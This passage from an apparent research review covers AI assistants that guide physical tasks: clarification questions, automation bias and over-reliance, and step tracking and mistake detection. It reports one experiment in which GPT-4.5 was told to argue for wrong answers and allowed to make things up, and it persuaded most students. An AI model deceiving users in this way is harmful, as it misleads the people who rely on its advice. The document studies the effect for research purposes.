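A model that guesses wrong could in principle correct itself when the user later supplies more information. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising. They split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one arithmetic problem, the simulated user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, and later gave the number of snowballs he needed and the rate at which they melted.

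In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models performed on average 39% worse when they received an instruction in pieces than when they received it all at once. Models that received all the pieces together in a list reached 95% of their normal performance, so rewording the instruction was not the main cause of the drop. Splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to lower performance in the two models that the researchers tested for this.

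Laban and colleagues traced much of the loss to premature answers. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored 30.9 out of 100 when the model first proposed a solution in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Early solutions contained assumptions about missing details, and the models kept building on those assumptions after the user had supplied the actual details. Repeating all the information at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77 on four of the tasks, but it scored 93 when it had everything from the start.

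*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users were unusually passive, because they moved on to the next piece of information without correcting the model's wrong assumptions. On this view, a tentative early answer is reasonable, since a real user would reply "no, I meant the other one". The paper reports that rewriting the user's input to make the intention clear recovered much of the lost performance. The objection is convincing for an essay or a computer program, where the user can inspect the draft. In a guided task, a beginner may not be able to see that the assistant has assumed the wrong part or machine, and would then behave much like the passive simulated user.

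Better reasoning does not seem to solve this by itself. The two reasoning models in Laban and colleagues' study lost about as much performance as the other models. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that models with extended thinking wrote better code from complete requirements but did not ask substantially better questions about ambiguous ones.

More recent models show a related pattern when they do tasks on a computer. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the goal, context or constraints ambiguous or absent in each of 48 tasks. They ran five models from mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context), for 20,160 runs.

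Unclear goals cut the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and the test gave them no reply. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the intended constraints fell by 73 points. The agents finished the work but broke rules that the instruction had obscured or left out. Agents can't be blamed for breaking rules they never received, but the result shows that missing constraints are likely to go unnoticed because the work can continue without them. A person can likewise keep tightening a screw without knowing that the plastic will crack.

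Huang and colleagues also estimated how much it would have helped to answer the agents' questions. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked something with the average result for the same model and harness when given complete information. By this estimate, answers would have let the agents finish much of the work they had left undone, but most of the constraint violations would have remained, presumably because the agents seldom asked about constraints that weren't blocking their progress. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models, so an assistant's designer has considerable influence over how often it asks.

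### Training a model to ask

A developer can reduce the bias against questions by scoring a reply on how the conversation ends. Suppose an assistant has told a user who is replacing skateboard wheels to tighten the nut that holds a wheel on its axle, and the user says, "It's tight now." They probably mean that the nut is on firmly and the step is done. But they may mean that the wheel no longer turns, in which case they need to loosen the nut. SIGMA would probably assume the step is done and go on.

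Training on this example could work as follows:

1. A model generates the plausible readings of the remark, here "the nut is secure" and "the wheel is stuck".
2. The assistant produces several possible replies. It might give the next instruction, tell the user to loosen the nut, or ask, "Does the wheel still spin freely?"
3. Another model plays the user and continues the conversation from each reply, once for each reading.
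4. The developer scores the finished wheel in every continuation, averages the scores according to how likely each reading is, and deducts a little for any question.
5. Training makes the reply with the best average more likely in future.

The scores below are invented. A correctly fitted wheel scores 1, a badly fitted one scores 0, and a question costs 0.05.

| Reply | Nut is secure (80% likely) | Wheel is stuck (20% likely) | Average |
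|---|---|---|---|
| Give the next instruction | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Tell the user to loosen the nut | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Ask whether the wheel spins freely | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Asking scores highest. If the camera had shown the wheel spinning and the first reading were 98% likely, going on would score 0.98, more than asking. The training data therefore has to include clear remarks as well as ambiguous ones, or the model will learn to ask every time. The deduction for asking should depend on how disruptive an interruption would be at that moment.

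Asking for clarification can help a lot when an instruction leaves out something essential. In *ClarEval* (2026), GPT-4o solved 89% of programming tasks after receiving the missing information and 9% when it had to guess. This gain is an upper limit, because the clarifications were complete and correct, and users often can't provide that.

Trained agents now ask in most of the cases where they should. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6% of underspecified instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, including clear ones. If both figures count the same decisions, the agent must have been slightly less accurate on clear instructions than on underspecified ones, and it asked needlessly on at least 16% of the clear ones. At that rate, it would ask about five unnecessary questions in a recipe with 30 clear steps.

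Telling a model to ask works less well. When Shaikh and colleagues added such an instruction to GPT-3.5's prompt in the emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, above the human rate of 28%. Clarification requests rose from none to 1.2%, but their timing matched that of people's requests no better than chance.

The 2025 study prompted models to ask more selectively. The researchers trained a small model on WildChat to predict, from the user's message alone, whether the user would later have to correct or clarify something. They added an instruction to ask only for messages where it predicted such a problem or a likely follow-up. They tested this on prompts from real conversations, some of which needed a question and some of which didn't. Without the added instructions, models scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected from chance, because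 they almost never asked. With them, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54%. That figure probably overstates how well the method works, since the researchers had used similar predictors to choose the test prompts, and on ordinary conversations the predictor was only modestly better than chance.

All these tests used text, and the simulated users in the training procedure above know what they mean. A real user may not know there is a second possibility, so the wording of the question matters. If the assistant asks "Do you mean that the nut is tight enough?", a user who hasn't tried the wheel will probably say yes. If it asks "Does the wheel still spin freely?", the user can try it, and the answer is useful even if they had never thought about the wheel.

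## Why people follow instructions that are wrong

An assistant can ask a question such as "Does the wheel still spin freely?", which prompts the user to check the object. More often, the user asks the question and acts on the assistant's answer. When that answer or the original instruction is wrong, many users follow it anyway, even with evidence against it in plain view. Researchers have studied this behaviour in cockpits since the early 1990s, and later in cars, with a robot and with language models.

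### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias means relying on a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes it as a mental shortcut that people use instead of watching carefully, and distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, the user follows a wrong directive without checking it, or despite contradictory information. In an error of omission, the user misses a problem because the system did not report it.

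If an assistant misreads a recipe and tells a cook to bake at 250°C, a cook who does so with "180°C" printed on the packet in front of them makes an error of commission. If the assistant is supposed to watch a pan but gives no warning while the sauce burns, a cook who never looks makes an error of omission. Lee and colleagues use "omission" more broadly for their kitchen recordings, to cover any skipped step.

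Complacency is a related state in which someone watches a system less closely than they should because they assume that all is well. Complacency causes no errors as long as the system is right, so it can go unnoticed for a long time.

A beginner who has never seen a binding machine may also follow a wrong instruction because they have nothing to check it against, and in that case following it is reasonable.

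### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, call it over-reliance when the advice is wrong and the user follows it, and under-reliance when the advice is right and the user rejects it. Each gives a rate:

- over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice
- under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1, and the researchers picked the cars so that the verdict was right exactly 75% of the time. For a quarter of the participants, the model gave only an overall verdict. Every 100 decisions by this group broke down roughly as follows.

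| | Followed the advice | Rejected the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 51 | 24 | 75 |
| Advice wrong | 14 | 11 | 25 |

Participants followed wrong advice in 14 of 25 cases (56% over-reliance) and rejected right advice in 24 of 75 (32% under-reliance). Rejecting right advice caused more errors overall because right advice was three times as common. Participants made the correct decision 62 times in 100, but would have been correct 75 times if they had followed every verdict.

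A high over-reliance rate should also be compared with a baseline, because people might have made the same mistakes without advice. Chen and colleagues had 95 people judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, with and without labels from GPT-4. On the items that GPT-4 labelled wrongly, people who saw no label were wrong 52 to 54% of the time. With the labels, experienced tutors were wrong 65 to 75% of the time and other participants 76 to 84%, depending on how the screen presented the advice. So the advice added roughly 14 to 30 percentage points to the error rate, and the rest came from the difficulty of the items.

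### Checklists and a damaged engine

A cockpit crew usually has something to check against. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) had crews handle an engine problem in a flight simulator, using either a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes two such electronic designs from the same NASA simulator. One required the crew to acknowledge each item by hand, while the other sensed which items were complete and marked them automatically.

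The crews had to decide which of two engines was more badly damaged and needed to be shut down. Skitka writes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five later studies, that the automated system indicated severe damage to one engine while the traditional instruments pointed to the other. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 75% of crews with the self-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists. These figures seem to come from the same simulation.

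Those percentages are probably based on very few crews. Degani and Palmer tested twelve crews on three checklists. If the percentages come from those crews, split evenly among the checklists, they represent one of four crews compared with three of four. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in that direction about a quarter of the time.

Mosier and colleagues argue that a self-marking checklist encourages crews to judge the state of the aircraft from the checklist instead of the aircraft itself. They saw a similar risk when crews carried out the steps from memory, which also discourages people from gathering information, so the problem isn't limited to computers. An assistant that displays ticks beside finished steps creates the same temptation to look at the tick, instead of the filter, to see whether the filter is in.

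### A flight task with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none. Skitka's NASA report describes in detail what is evidently the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point.

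Half of the participants had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. Each participant faced 100 events over eight flights of about eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave wrong directions for another six.

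| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 6 where the aid stayed silent: missed | 41% | 3% |
| 6 where the aid was wrong: followed the directive | 65% | – |
| 88 where the aid was right: correct response | 94% | 82% |
| All 100: correct response | 89% | 84% |

The first row is the best evidence of automation bias in this literature, because both groups faced identical events with identical instruments. Errors of commission can't be compared between the groups, because people without the aid received no directives. Still, all but one of the 39 aided participants in the analysis made at least one error of commission, and nearly a quarter made all six.

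In the 1999 paper, participants with the aid did better over all 100 events than those without it. The abstract reports that unaided participants outperformed aided ones, which is true for the events where the aid failed. The aided group gained about eleven correct responses where the aid was right and lost about six where it was wrong. Anyone who had followed the aid every time would have scored 88. The aided participants averaged 88.7, so they barely improved on the aid, although they had accurate gauges in front of them the whole time.

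Whether this is a bad trade-off depends on how serious the errors are. Eleven extra button presses would not make up for shutting down a healthy engine. The students had only course credit at stake, which may have made them careless, but Aviation Today describes professional pilots behaving similarly. On simulated flights, the pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other fire indicators were available. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

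### The evacuation robot

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would keep following a robot they had just seen fail. The robot first guided each of 26 participants through a building to a room, and it did this badly for half of them. Minutes later, the researchers released artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. The robot then indicated a way out, and all 26 participants followed it, including those it had guided badly. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

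It's hard to say what the participants were trusting. They knew they were in a study, and they could reasonably assume that the researchers would not let a robot lead them into a fire. They may also have thought the study required them to follow the robot. Because everyone followed it, the experiment also couldn't measure how much the earlier failure mattered. The failure might have reduced people's trust considerably and still left enough for them to follow the robot.

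The same doubt applies outside the laboratory. Someone who uses an assistant at work may be trusting the employer who installed it, or assuming that a company would not sell untested guidance.

### Drivers and navigation devices

People in experiments may follow wrong instructions because they trust the experimenter, a problem that real incidents avoid. For *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues searched a database of English-language news published since 2010. They found 158 incidents in which a navigation device played a part, and 52 people died in them. Of the incidents, 57% were crashes, 20% involved vehicles that got stranded or stuck, and 16% were long detours.

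Of the 120 incidents with an identifiable technological cause, 64 (53%) happened where the map contained the road but had missing or wrong information about it. Information about the road's physical features, such as its width or surface, was missing or wrong in 30 incidents, and the clearance height under bridges and other obstacles in another 17. Only five incidents involved roads or places missing from the map altogether. The device announces a turn in the same voice whether or not the map data behind it is complete and correct.

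Ambiguous instructions cause errors in driving as well as in assembly tasks. One night, a driver's navigation device told him to turn right where a motorway ramp ran beside a railway line, and he turned onto the tracks. He drove along them for ten kilometres and survived by jumping out before a train destroyed the car.

In the incidents where the reports gave enough information to tell, 78% of the drivers were away from their home area. A woman who drove into a swamp explained, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay". She had probably seen the ground getting wet, but she lacked the local knowledge to conclude from it that the device was wrong. Beginners in a guided task are often in her position.

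These figures can't give a rate of over-reliance because they come from news reports, which record disasters. The reports include some of the drivers who followed bad directions and came to harm, but leave out those who saw the mud and turned round and those who followed a bad route and arrived late but unhurt. Journalists also favour deaths and odd stories, which may partly explain why single-vehicle collisions made up 57% of the crashes in the collection but only 15% in a representative American sample. Some of the incidents also had little to do with wrong advice. In several, the driver hit a cyclist or pedestrian while adjusting the device.

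### Wrong advice from language models

Unlike a navigation device, a language model can argue for its advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects people's judgement. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5 in a text chat. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. The students knew only that their advisor might not always be correct.

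In the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each discussion. In the fifth, the model argued against each student's answer. It persuaded 95% of students who had seen it be right every time, 80% of those who had seen it be right half the time, and 61% of those who had seen it be wrong all four times. About 40% would have switched at random, because the researchers had chosen questions the students felt unsure about.

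Students did learn from the model's record, but a perfect record also made them vulnerable to its errors. When the model had been right four times and then produced an argument for a false answer, 96% of students accepted that answer.

Jones and colleagues report that a consistently right model was more persuasive than a consistently wrong one only when people received feedback. With feedback, the right model persuaded people 67% of the time and the wrong one 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%. Both are below the 61% found in the first experiment, probably because the later experiments used questions on which people felt confident.

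Some wrong instructions take much longer to notice than others. A user notices at once if a screw doesn't fit, but finds out that a drink has too little lime juice only when someone tastes it. A badly seated part may hold for months before it fails. By then, the user may no longer connect the fault with the instruction, and so may keep trusting the assistant as much as before.

These were quiz questions, and GPT-4.5 was trying to mislead. A current assistant would make fewer mistakes and would not deliberately defend them, though it might explain a mistaken belief just as fluently. The used-car experiment involved no such deception, yet its participants still followed more than half of the wrong verdicts. People may also accept a false statement even after noticing that something is wrong. *Behavioral indicators of overreliance during interaction with conversational language models*, a 2026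 study summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), recorded 77 people working with a model whose answers included plausible falsehoods. Those who relied on the model most tended to skip reading the task properly at the start, and they sometimes hesitated over a false statement before accepting it.

### Why people do not check

The explanation with the most direct support is that checking takes effort. In another of Skitka's studies, 70 students imagined that they were pilots who heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The students chose between the computer and the gauges 18 times, with different stated reliabilities each time. On average, they showed no preference for the computer and went with whichever source was more reliable.

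Skitka concludes that errors of commission happen mainly because people don't look at the other evidence, rather than because they look at it and discount it. This fits the flight task, where people had to look away from a moving target to check. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people imagining an emergency at a desk have plenty of attention for both sources, and a busy person can look straight at a gauge without taking in what it shows. In physical work, checking can take far more than a glance. A user may have to take an assembly apart again to find out whether an insert is the right way up.

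Divided attention contributes, but it can't be the whole cause. The students without an aid had the same joystick and gauges, and they missed only 3% of the events for which the aid gave the other group no prompt. People seem to neglect their instruments when they are busy *and* have something else to rely on. The aid didn't free up attention for the joystick either, since the students who had it tracked the target no better than the unaided group and rated the work as equally difficult.

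An aid's good record gives people a reason to stop checking it, but the aided students did not believe that their aid was infallible. On average they estimated that it caught 81% of events, when it caught 94%, and they still missed the events it missed. In the quiz experiments, people trusted the model a great deal before it had any record, and Jones and colleagues found that their reliance mostly fell as they learned of its errors.

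In the Aviation Today interview, Skitka gives two more reasons. People may assume that a computer is smarter than they are, or they may treat it as a teammate who shares the responsibility and make less effort, as people do in groups. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of commission, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered after the flights, so their answers may just describe what they had done. Adding a second person didn't help in a further study, where 48 pairs made about as many errors as 48 people working alone.

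The last experiment of Jones and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of authority. People accepted a language model's position 83% of the time and a human advisor's 65% of the time, but that gap may be due as much to the quality of the arguments as to the status of the machine. In a separate experiment, a conversation with the model persuaded people much more than a bare statement of its answer did. Deference to computers alone would not explain that difference.

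Time pressure is the most intuitive cause, but also the least tested. The robot study had a fire alarm, and in the flight task a gauge reset itself after ten seconds, but neither study compared hurried people with unhurried ones. The car buyers had no deadline, and the software made them spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, so haste is clearly not necessary for over-reliance, though it may well make it worse.

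Aviation Today raises self-doubt as another possible reason. A pilot who sees a surprising message may suspect that he has lost track of what is happening before he suspects the computer. For a beginner this is often sensible, since the mistake is usually the beginner's.

### When rejecting right advice costs more

Most of these studies were designed to detect over-reliance, so they deliberately included wrong advice. When advice is usually right and people have some confidence in their own judgement, they can do worse by ignoring it than by following it. Across all four versions of the used-car screen, participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of decisions and followed wrong advice in about 15%. When they overrode the model, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. All of them had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, which may have been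 just enough to make them overrule a more accurate model.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern among the experienced tutors. GPT-4 labeled 16 of every 20 items correctly. When the tutors saw a label without an explanation, they got about 3.3 of those 20 decisions wrong by rejecting correct labels and 2.6 by following wrong ones. The other participants, recruited online, got about 2.1 wrong by rejecting correct labels and 3.0 by following wrong ones. The tutors got 70% of their decisions right, which was barely better than with no AI and below the online group's 74%.

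The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39 for the online participants, so professional pride may not explain the difference between the groups. When both groups worked unaided, the tutors did no better than the online participants, so their training gave them confidence but no advantage at the task. An experienced repairer who overrules an assistant about a familiar machine may have much better grounds than the tutors had.

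The balance between over-reliance and under-reliance depends on how often the advice is wrong. At the rates in the worked count, 56% over-reliance and 32% under-reliance, the two cause equal losses when about 36% of the advice is wrong. If only 5% were wrong, people would lose about three decisions in 100 to over-reliance and 30 to under-reliance. Those rates would change as the advice improved, because people who get feedback learn to follow a good advisor more. But as assistants improve, wrong advice will tend to become rarer faster than users become willing to accept right advice, at least among users who think they know the job.

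Errors in physical work vary in severity, which a simple count of decisions doesn't capture. A cook who ignores good advice about resting the dough gets a slightly worse loaf, but someone who follows a wrong instruction to mix two cleaning products may end up in hospital. When people can undo a step, under-relying on a good assistant probably does more harm than over-relying on it. But following a single wrong instruction on a step they can't undo may do more harm than ignoring a great many right ones.

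## How assistants track progress and detect mistakes

The simplest way for an assistant to track a task is to trust the user to report when a step is done, as SIGMA does when someone says "next step".

Suppose someone is making a candle. The assistant tells them to glue the wick to the bottom of the jar, and they say "done", although the glue hasn't held. The assistant records the wick as attached, so it tells them to pour the wax. If they ask why the wick is floating, the assistant may blame the temperature of the wax, because it assumes the glue held. Later it tells them to trim the wick, which by then is lying on its side in solid wax. All of this advice would have been reasonable if the record had been correct.

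An assistant's record can also miss a step that the person has completed. Ye and colleagues compared RegulAR with a simpler assistant that often lost track of what people had done. The simpler assistant repeatedly told one participant to add milk to her scrambled eggs after she had already added it, and she over-diluted the mixture even though she had rated her familiarity with the task at 6 out of 7.

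To avoid both kinds of error, an assistant needs evidence about the work that doesn't depend on the user's reports.

### Tracking steps with a smartwatch

Some of that evidence can come from motion and sound. Arakawa, Yakura and colleagues (2022), in *PrISM-Tracker*, used a smartwatch because cameras are costly and raise privacy concerns. Their system estimates which step the user is on as follows:

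1. Every 0.2 seconds, neural networks summarise the latest 2 seconds of motion and 2.88 seconds of sound. A classifier turns the summary into a probability for each step of the task.
2. The software keeps many possible histories of the session. Each ends with a step and the time the user has spent on it, such as "grinding beans, for ten seconds".
3. It extends each history by letting the user either stay on the step or move to another. The chance of staying depends on how long people usually take over the step. The chance of each move depends on how often people go from one step to the other.
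4. It multiplies the result by the classifier's latest probability for the step at the end of the history, and keeps the most probable history for each ending.
5. The last step in the most probable history overall is the system's estimate.

This extends the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the most probable sequence of events behind noisy observations. Arakawa and colleagues made it account for how long the user has been on a step, which the ordinary version ignores.

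In an invented example with one reading per second, a user has been grinding beans for ten seconds. In earlier sessions, 80% of people ground for at least ten seconds and 60% for at least eleven, so the chance that the user keeps grinding for another second is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. After grinding, 70% of people pressed down the coffee next and 30% steamed the milk. Then a hiss in the background leads the classifier to favour steaming.

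| Possible history | Chance of staying or moving | Classifier's probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still grinding | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Moved to pressing | 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 | 0.2 | 0.035 |
| Moved to steaming | 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 | 0.7 | 0.053 |

The estimate remains "grinding", although the classifier gave steaming seven times the probability, so a brief noise doesn't change the record. If the noise lasts and the same readings come again a second later, the steaming history scores about 0.037 and the grinding history about 0.006, so the estimate changes to "steaming".

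Arakawa and colleagues tested the method on people making a latte (19 steps) and on 23 skin-cancer patients practising wound care in a clinic (12 steps). With the software allowed a delay of three seconds, smoothing raised the share of moments at which it identified the right step from 57.1% to 71.0% for the latte and from 37.3% to 56.7% for wound care. Smoothing helped a great deal with steps such as placing the cup, which takes about four seconds and makes little sound. The classifier alone often missed this step, but smoothing could infer it from the order because it nearly always follows the same two steps.

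Relying on the usual order of steps helps a tracker follow people who do the task correctly, but makes it worse at noticing mistakes. The algorithm allows only the transitions between steps that are in its map of the task. If nobody in the recorded sessions skipped placing the cup, the software can't represent a user who does, and will insert a brief cup-placing step between the neighbouring ones. The system also can't handle two steps at once, such as washing the filter while the milk steams.

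When the estimate of the user's current step is uncertain, the software can ask "What are you doing?" or "Are you doing X?", or tell the user in advance to report when they start a particular step. Arakawa and colleagues simulated users who always answered correctly, and found that two answers per session improved accuracy by 4.4% for latte-making and 15.6% for wound care. Real users would help less, since they may forget to report a step or the software may misinterpret what they say.

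Arakawa (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration in physical tasks*, describes another way to cope with an unreliable record of the user's progress, which is to state the recorded step in the answer. The assistant might say, "If you are washing your hands, then the next step is cutting vegetables." A user who is doing something else can then correct the assistant. He also reports that the approach needs 10 to 20 recorded sessions of each new task, with every step labelled.

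### How RegulAR follows a task

RegulAR needs no recorded sessions, because it combines a general-purpose model with the written instructions. Before the task begins, GPT-5 turns the instructions into a dependency graph, a map showing which steps the user must finish before starting others. Each step is a small goal, such as preparing the batter, and contains one or more actions, such as adding the flour. The user can do the actions within a step in any order unless the instructions specify one.

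A simplified graph for the candle might look like this:

| Step | What must come first |
|---|---|
| Melt the wax | Nothing |
| Fix the wick in the jar | Nothing |
| Pour the wax | Melt the wax; fix the wick |
| Trim the wick | Pour the wax |

GPT-5 also describes what each action looks like while it is under way and when it is finished, gives examples of possible errors, and rates the risk of skipping the action. Ye and colleagues checked the graphs for ten sets of instructions, which contained 176 actions in total. On average, 5.2% of the actions and 3.3% of the dependencies contained an error, and 92.2% of the descriptions of finished actions were correct.

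During the task, RegulAR repeats a cycle every five seconds:

1. The headset supplies a short run of recent camera frames, one per second, and the software adds the current state of the graph.
2. A smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, returns the step and action it identifies and a status: not started, in progress, complete or error. It also labels any modification, addition or slip.
3. The software checks whether the user has completed everything that must come before this action. If not, it infers an omission.
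4. It rejects changes that contradict the record. For example, a completed action can't go back to "in progress" unless an error has occurred.
5. It updates the graph and the recommended next action.

A camera can't film a skipped step, but the software can use the graph to infer one from a later action that depends on it, such as a user pouring wax into a jar when the record shows no wick. The software therefore detects the mistake only after the user has started pouring. It also misses skipped steps that no later action depends on, such as adding a pinch of salt at the very end.

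Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a five-second cycle can miss brief actions. The software cannot distinguish an action the camera missed from one the user skipped, so the rule can also produce false alarms.

### Scoring the impact of an error

RegulAR gives each error an impact score, which determines how noticeable the warning is. It calculates the score starting with the actions the error affects. These are the unfinished prerequisites for an omission, and the faulty action and the actions that follow from it for other errors.

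Each affected action has an importance between 0 and 1, the average of two fractions. The first is the number of later actions that depend on it, divided by the highest such number for any action in the task. The second is the length of the longest chain of work from that action to the end of the task, divided by the longest such chain in the task. If nine later actions depend on an action and the maximum is ten, the first fraction is 0.9. If its longest chain has seven links and the maximum is ten, the second is 0.7, so the importance is 0.8.

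The software multiplies importance by risk, which comes from the graph for omissions and partly from the model's judgement of severity for other errors. It then combines the affected actions with this formula:

I = 1 − product of (1 − importance × risk)

Suppose an error affects two actions. One has an importance of 0.8 and a risk of 0.5, which multiply to 0.4. The other has an importance of 0.5 and a risk of 0.4, which multiply to 0.2. The error's impact is 1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.52. Adding the two products would give 0.6 here and could exceed 1 if the error affected more actions, but the formula's result never exceeds 1.

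The same formula gives the chance that at least one of several independent events happens. But nobody measured the inputs as probabilities, so the result is useful only for ranking errors, and 0.52 doesn't mean a 52% chance of spoiling the candle.

Even as a ranking, the score can underrate actions at the end of a task. Turning off the hob may be the last action in a recipe, so no other action depends on it and its chain has only one link. If the longest chain has ten links, the action's importance is 0.05, so its impact is only 0.05 even at the maximum risk of 1. The score measures how much of the remaining procedure an error could disturb, which is a poor guide to how much harm the error could do.

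### RegulAR compared with the same model without a graph

Twelve people from a university each made microwave scrambled eggs and a scented candle, using RegulAR for one task and the simpler assistant for the other. Both assistants used the same model, camera, instructions and five-second cycle, but the simpler one had no graph. The researchers removed some materials and added misleading ones, such as cocoa powder in place of pepper. They checked both assistants' records against what had happened.

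| | RegulAR | Same model without a graph |
|---|---|---|
| Actions identified correctly | 90% | 69% |
| Completed actions recorded as complete | 90% | 46% |
| Actions wrongly recorded as complete | 18 | 2 |
| Omissions detected | 76% of 21 | 67% of 18 |
| False omission alarms | 5 | 45 |
| Slips detected | 71% of 7 | 50% of 8 |
| Modifications detected | 80% of 59 | 67% of 30 |
| Additions detected | 91% of 22 | 100% of 16 |

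The graph's clearest benefit was fewer false omission alarms. Without it, the model raised about 57 omission alarms, of which 45 were wrong, often because the user had done the steps in a different but harmless order. For example, it prompted users to melt the wax first when they could just as well fix the wick first. The assistants with and without the graph differed much less in the share of real omissions they caught.

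About 18% of RegulAR's "complete" entries were wrong, compared with 8% for the simpler assistant, which marked far fewer actions as complete. The same error occurs when an assistant trusts a user's mistaken "done". A false "complete" also hides an omission, because it satisfies the rule that checks prerequisites, and the software makes it hard to undo. The graph seems to have made the record more complete and more stable, but also to have made some errors persist.

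Most of the evidence that RegulAR helped people comes from their own ratings. On a seven-point scale, they rated its recognition of their errors at 6.08, against 4.00 for the simpler assistant, and its tracking of their progress at 6.17, against 4.17. Ten of the twelve participants said they would choose it for future tasks. But the ratings for useful guidance, disruption and workload did not differ significantly. RegulAR also showed users the graph, while the simpler assistant showed only the current step, so some of the preference may be due to the display.

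Ye and colleagues did not directly measure whether people recovered from mistakes faster or left fewer uncorrected. Six participants said that RegulAR was slow to recognise what they were doing, and some warnings came too late. Li and colleagues write in their survey of such assistants that detecting an error five seconds late has little practical value. That seems about right for someone pouring hot wax, but too strict for a missing ingredient, which a cook can often still add.

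### When a graph is worth having

Other studies found less benefit from describing how steps depend on each other. Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection*, gave general video-language models a whole recording and asked them to divide it into steps and find the mistakes. A plain numbered list of steps worked at least as well as a full graph of the dependencies. Including the dependencies tended to confuse the models, because an early wrong guess affected how they interpreted everything after it.

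*PROVIA* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses software to build a graph of a task's steps from recordings of people doing the task correctly. The graphs were almost straight lines, with an average of 1.01 to 1.18 possible next steps at each point. Withholding the estimated position in the graph made little difference to how well the system ranked mistakes, and on one set of cooking videos the system did slightly better without it.

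These results are compatible with RegulAR's. Ozsoy and colleagues put the graph in the model's prompt, where the model could misuse it, whereas RegulAR also applies the graph as a fixed rule to the model's output. A graph contains more information than a list only when the user can do the steps in more than one order. RegulAR's advantage was greatest in those cases, where the other assistant mistook a harmless change of order for an omission. For a task with one fixed order, such as wound care, a list would probably work as well.

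Wen and colleagues found it more useful to keep two separate records, one of what the user did and one of the progress that counts. Suppose someone pours water into an empty bowl when the recipe calls for the bowl with the oats. The first record includes the pouring, but the second doesn't advance. When the user tips the water into the oats, the software can classify this as a repair because the first record still includes the misplaced water. With a limit of one false alarm every ten minutes, the system found 15.4% of the mistakes in a set of cooking videos, but only 11.2% when the researchers erased the first record before each step.

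### How well current systems detect mistakes

Even 15.4% is low, yet other recent papers report scores above 80%. The difference has a lot to do with what each test requires.

The highest scores come from EgoPER, Lee and colleagues' collection of staged kitchen videos covering five simple recipes. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to compare the video with the written instructions during the task. The software starts with five seconds of video and adds five seconds at a time until the model finds a completed attempt at a step. The model then outputs the step, its start and end times, and whether the user did it correctly.

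The trained model scored 84.1% on F1, a measure that falls both when a system misses mistakes and when it raises false alarms. This version averages the scores for faulty and correct steps. Without the training, the same model scored 8.9%. The untrained model still classified 88.7% of the steps correctly, but a program that called every step correct would do about as well, because 621 of the 694 steps in the test contained no error.

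The results varied by type of error:

| Type of error | Number in the test | Found | Alarms of this type that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification | 33 | 28 | 28 of 32 |
| Addition | 16 | 13 | 13 of 20 |
| Slip | 19 | 11 | 11 of 20 |

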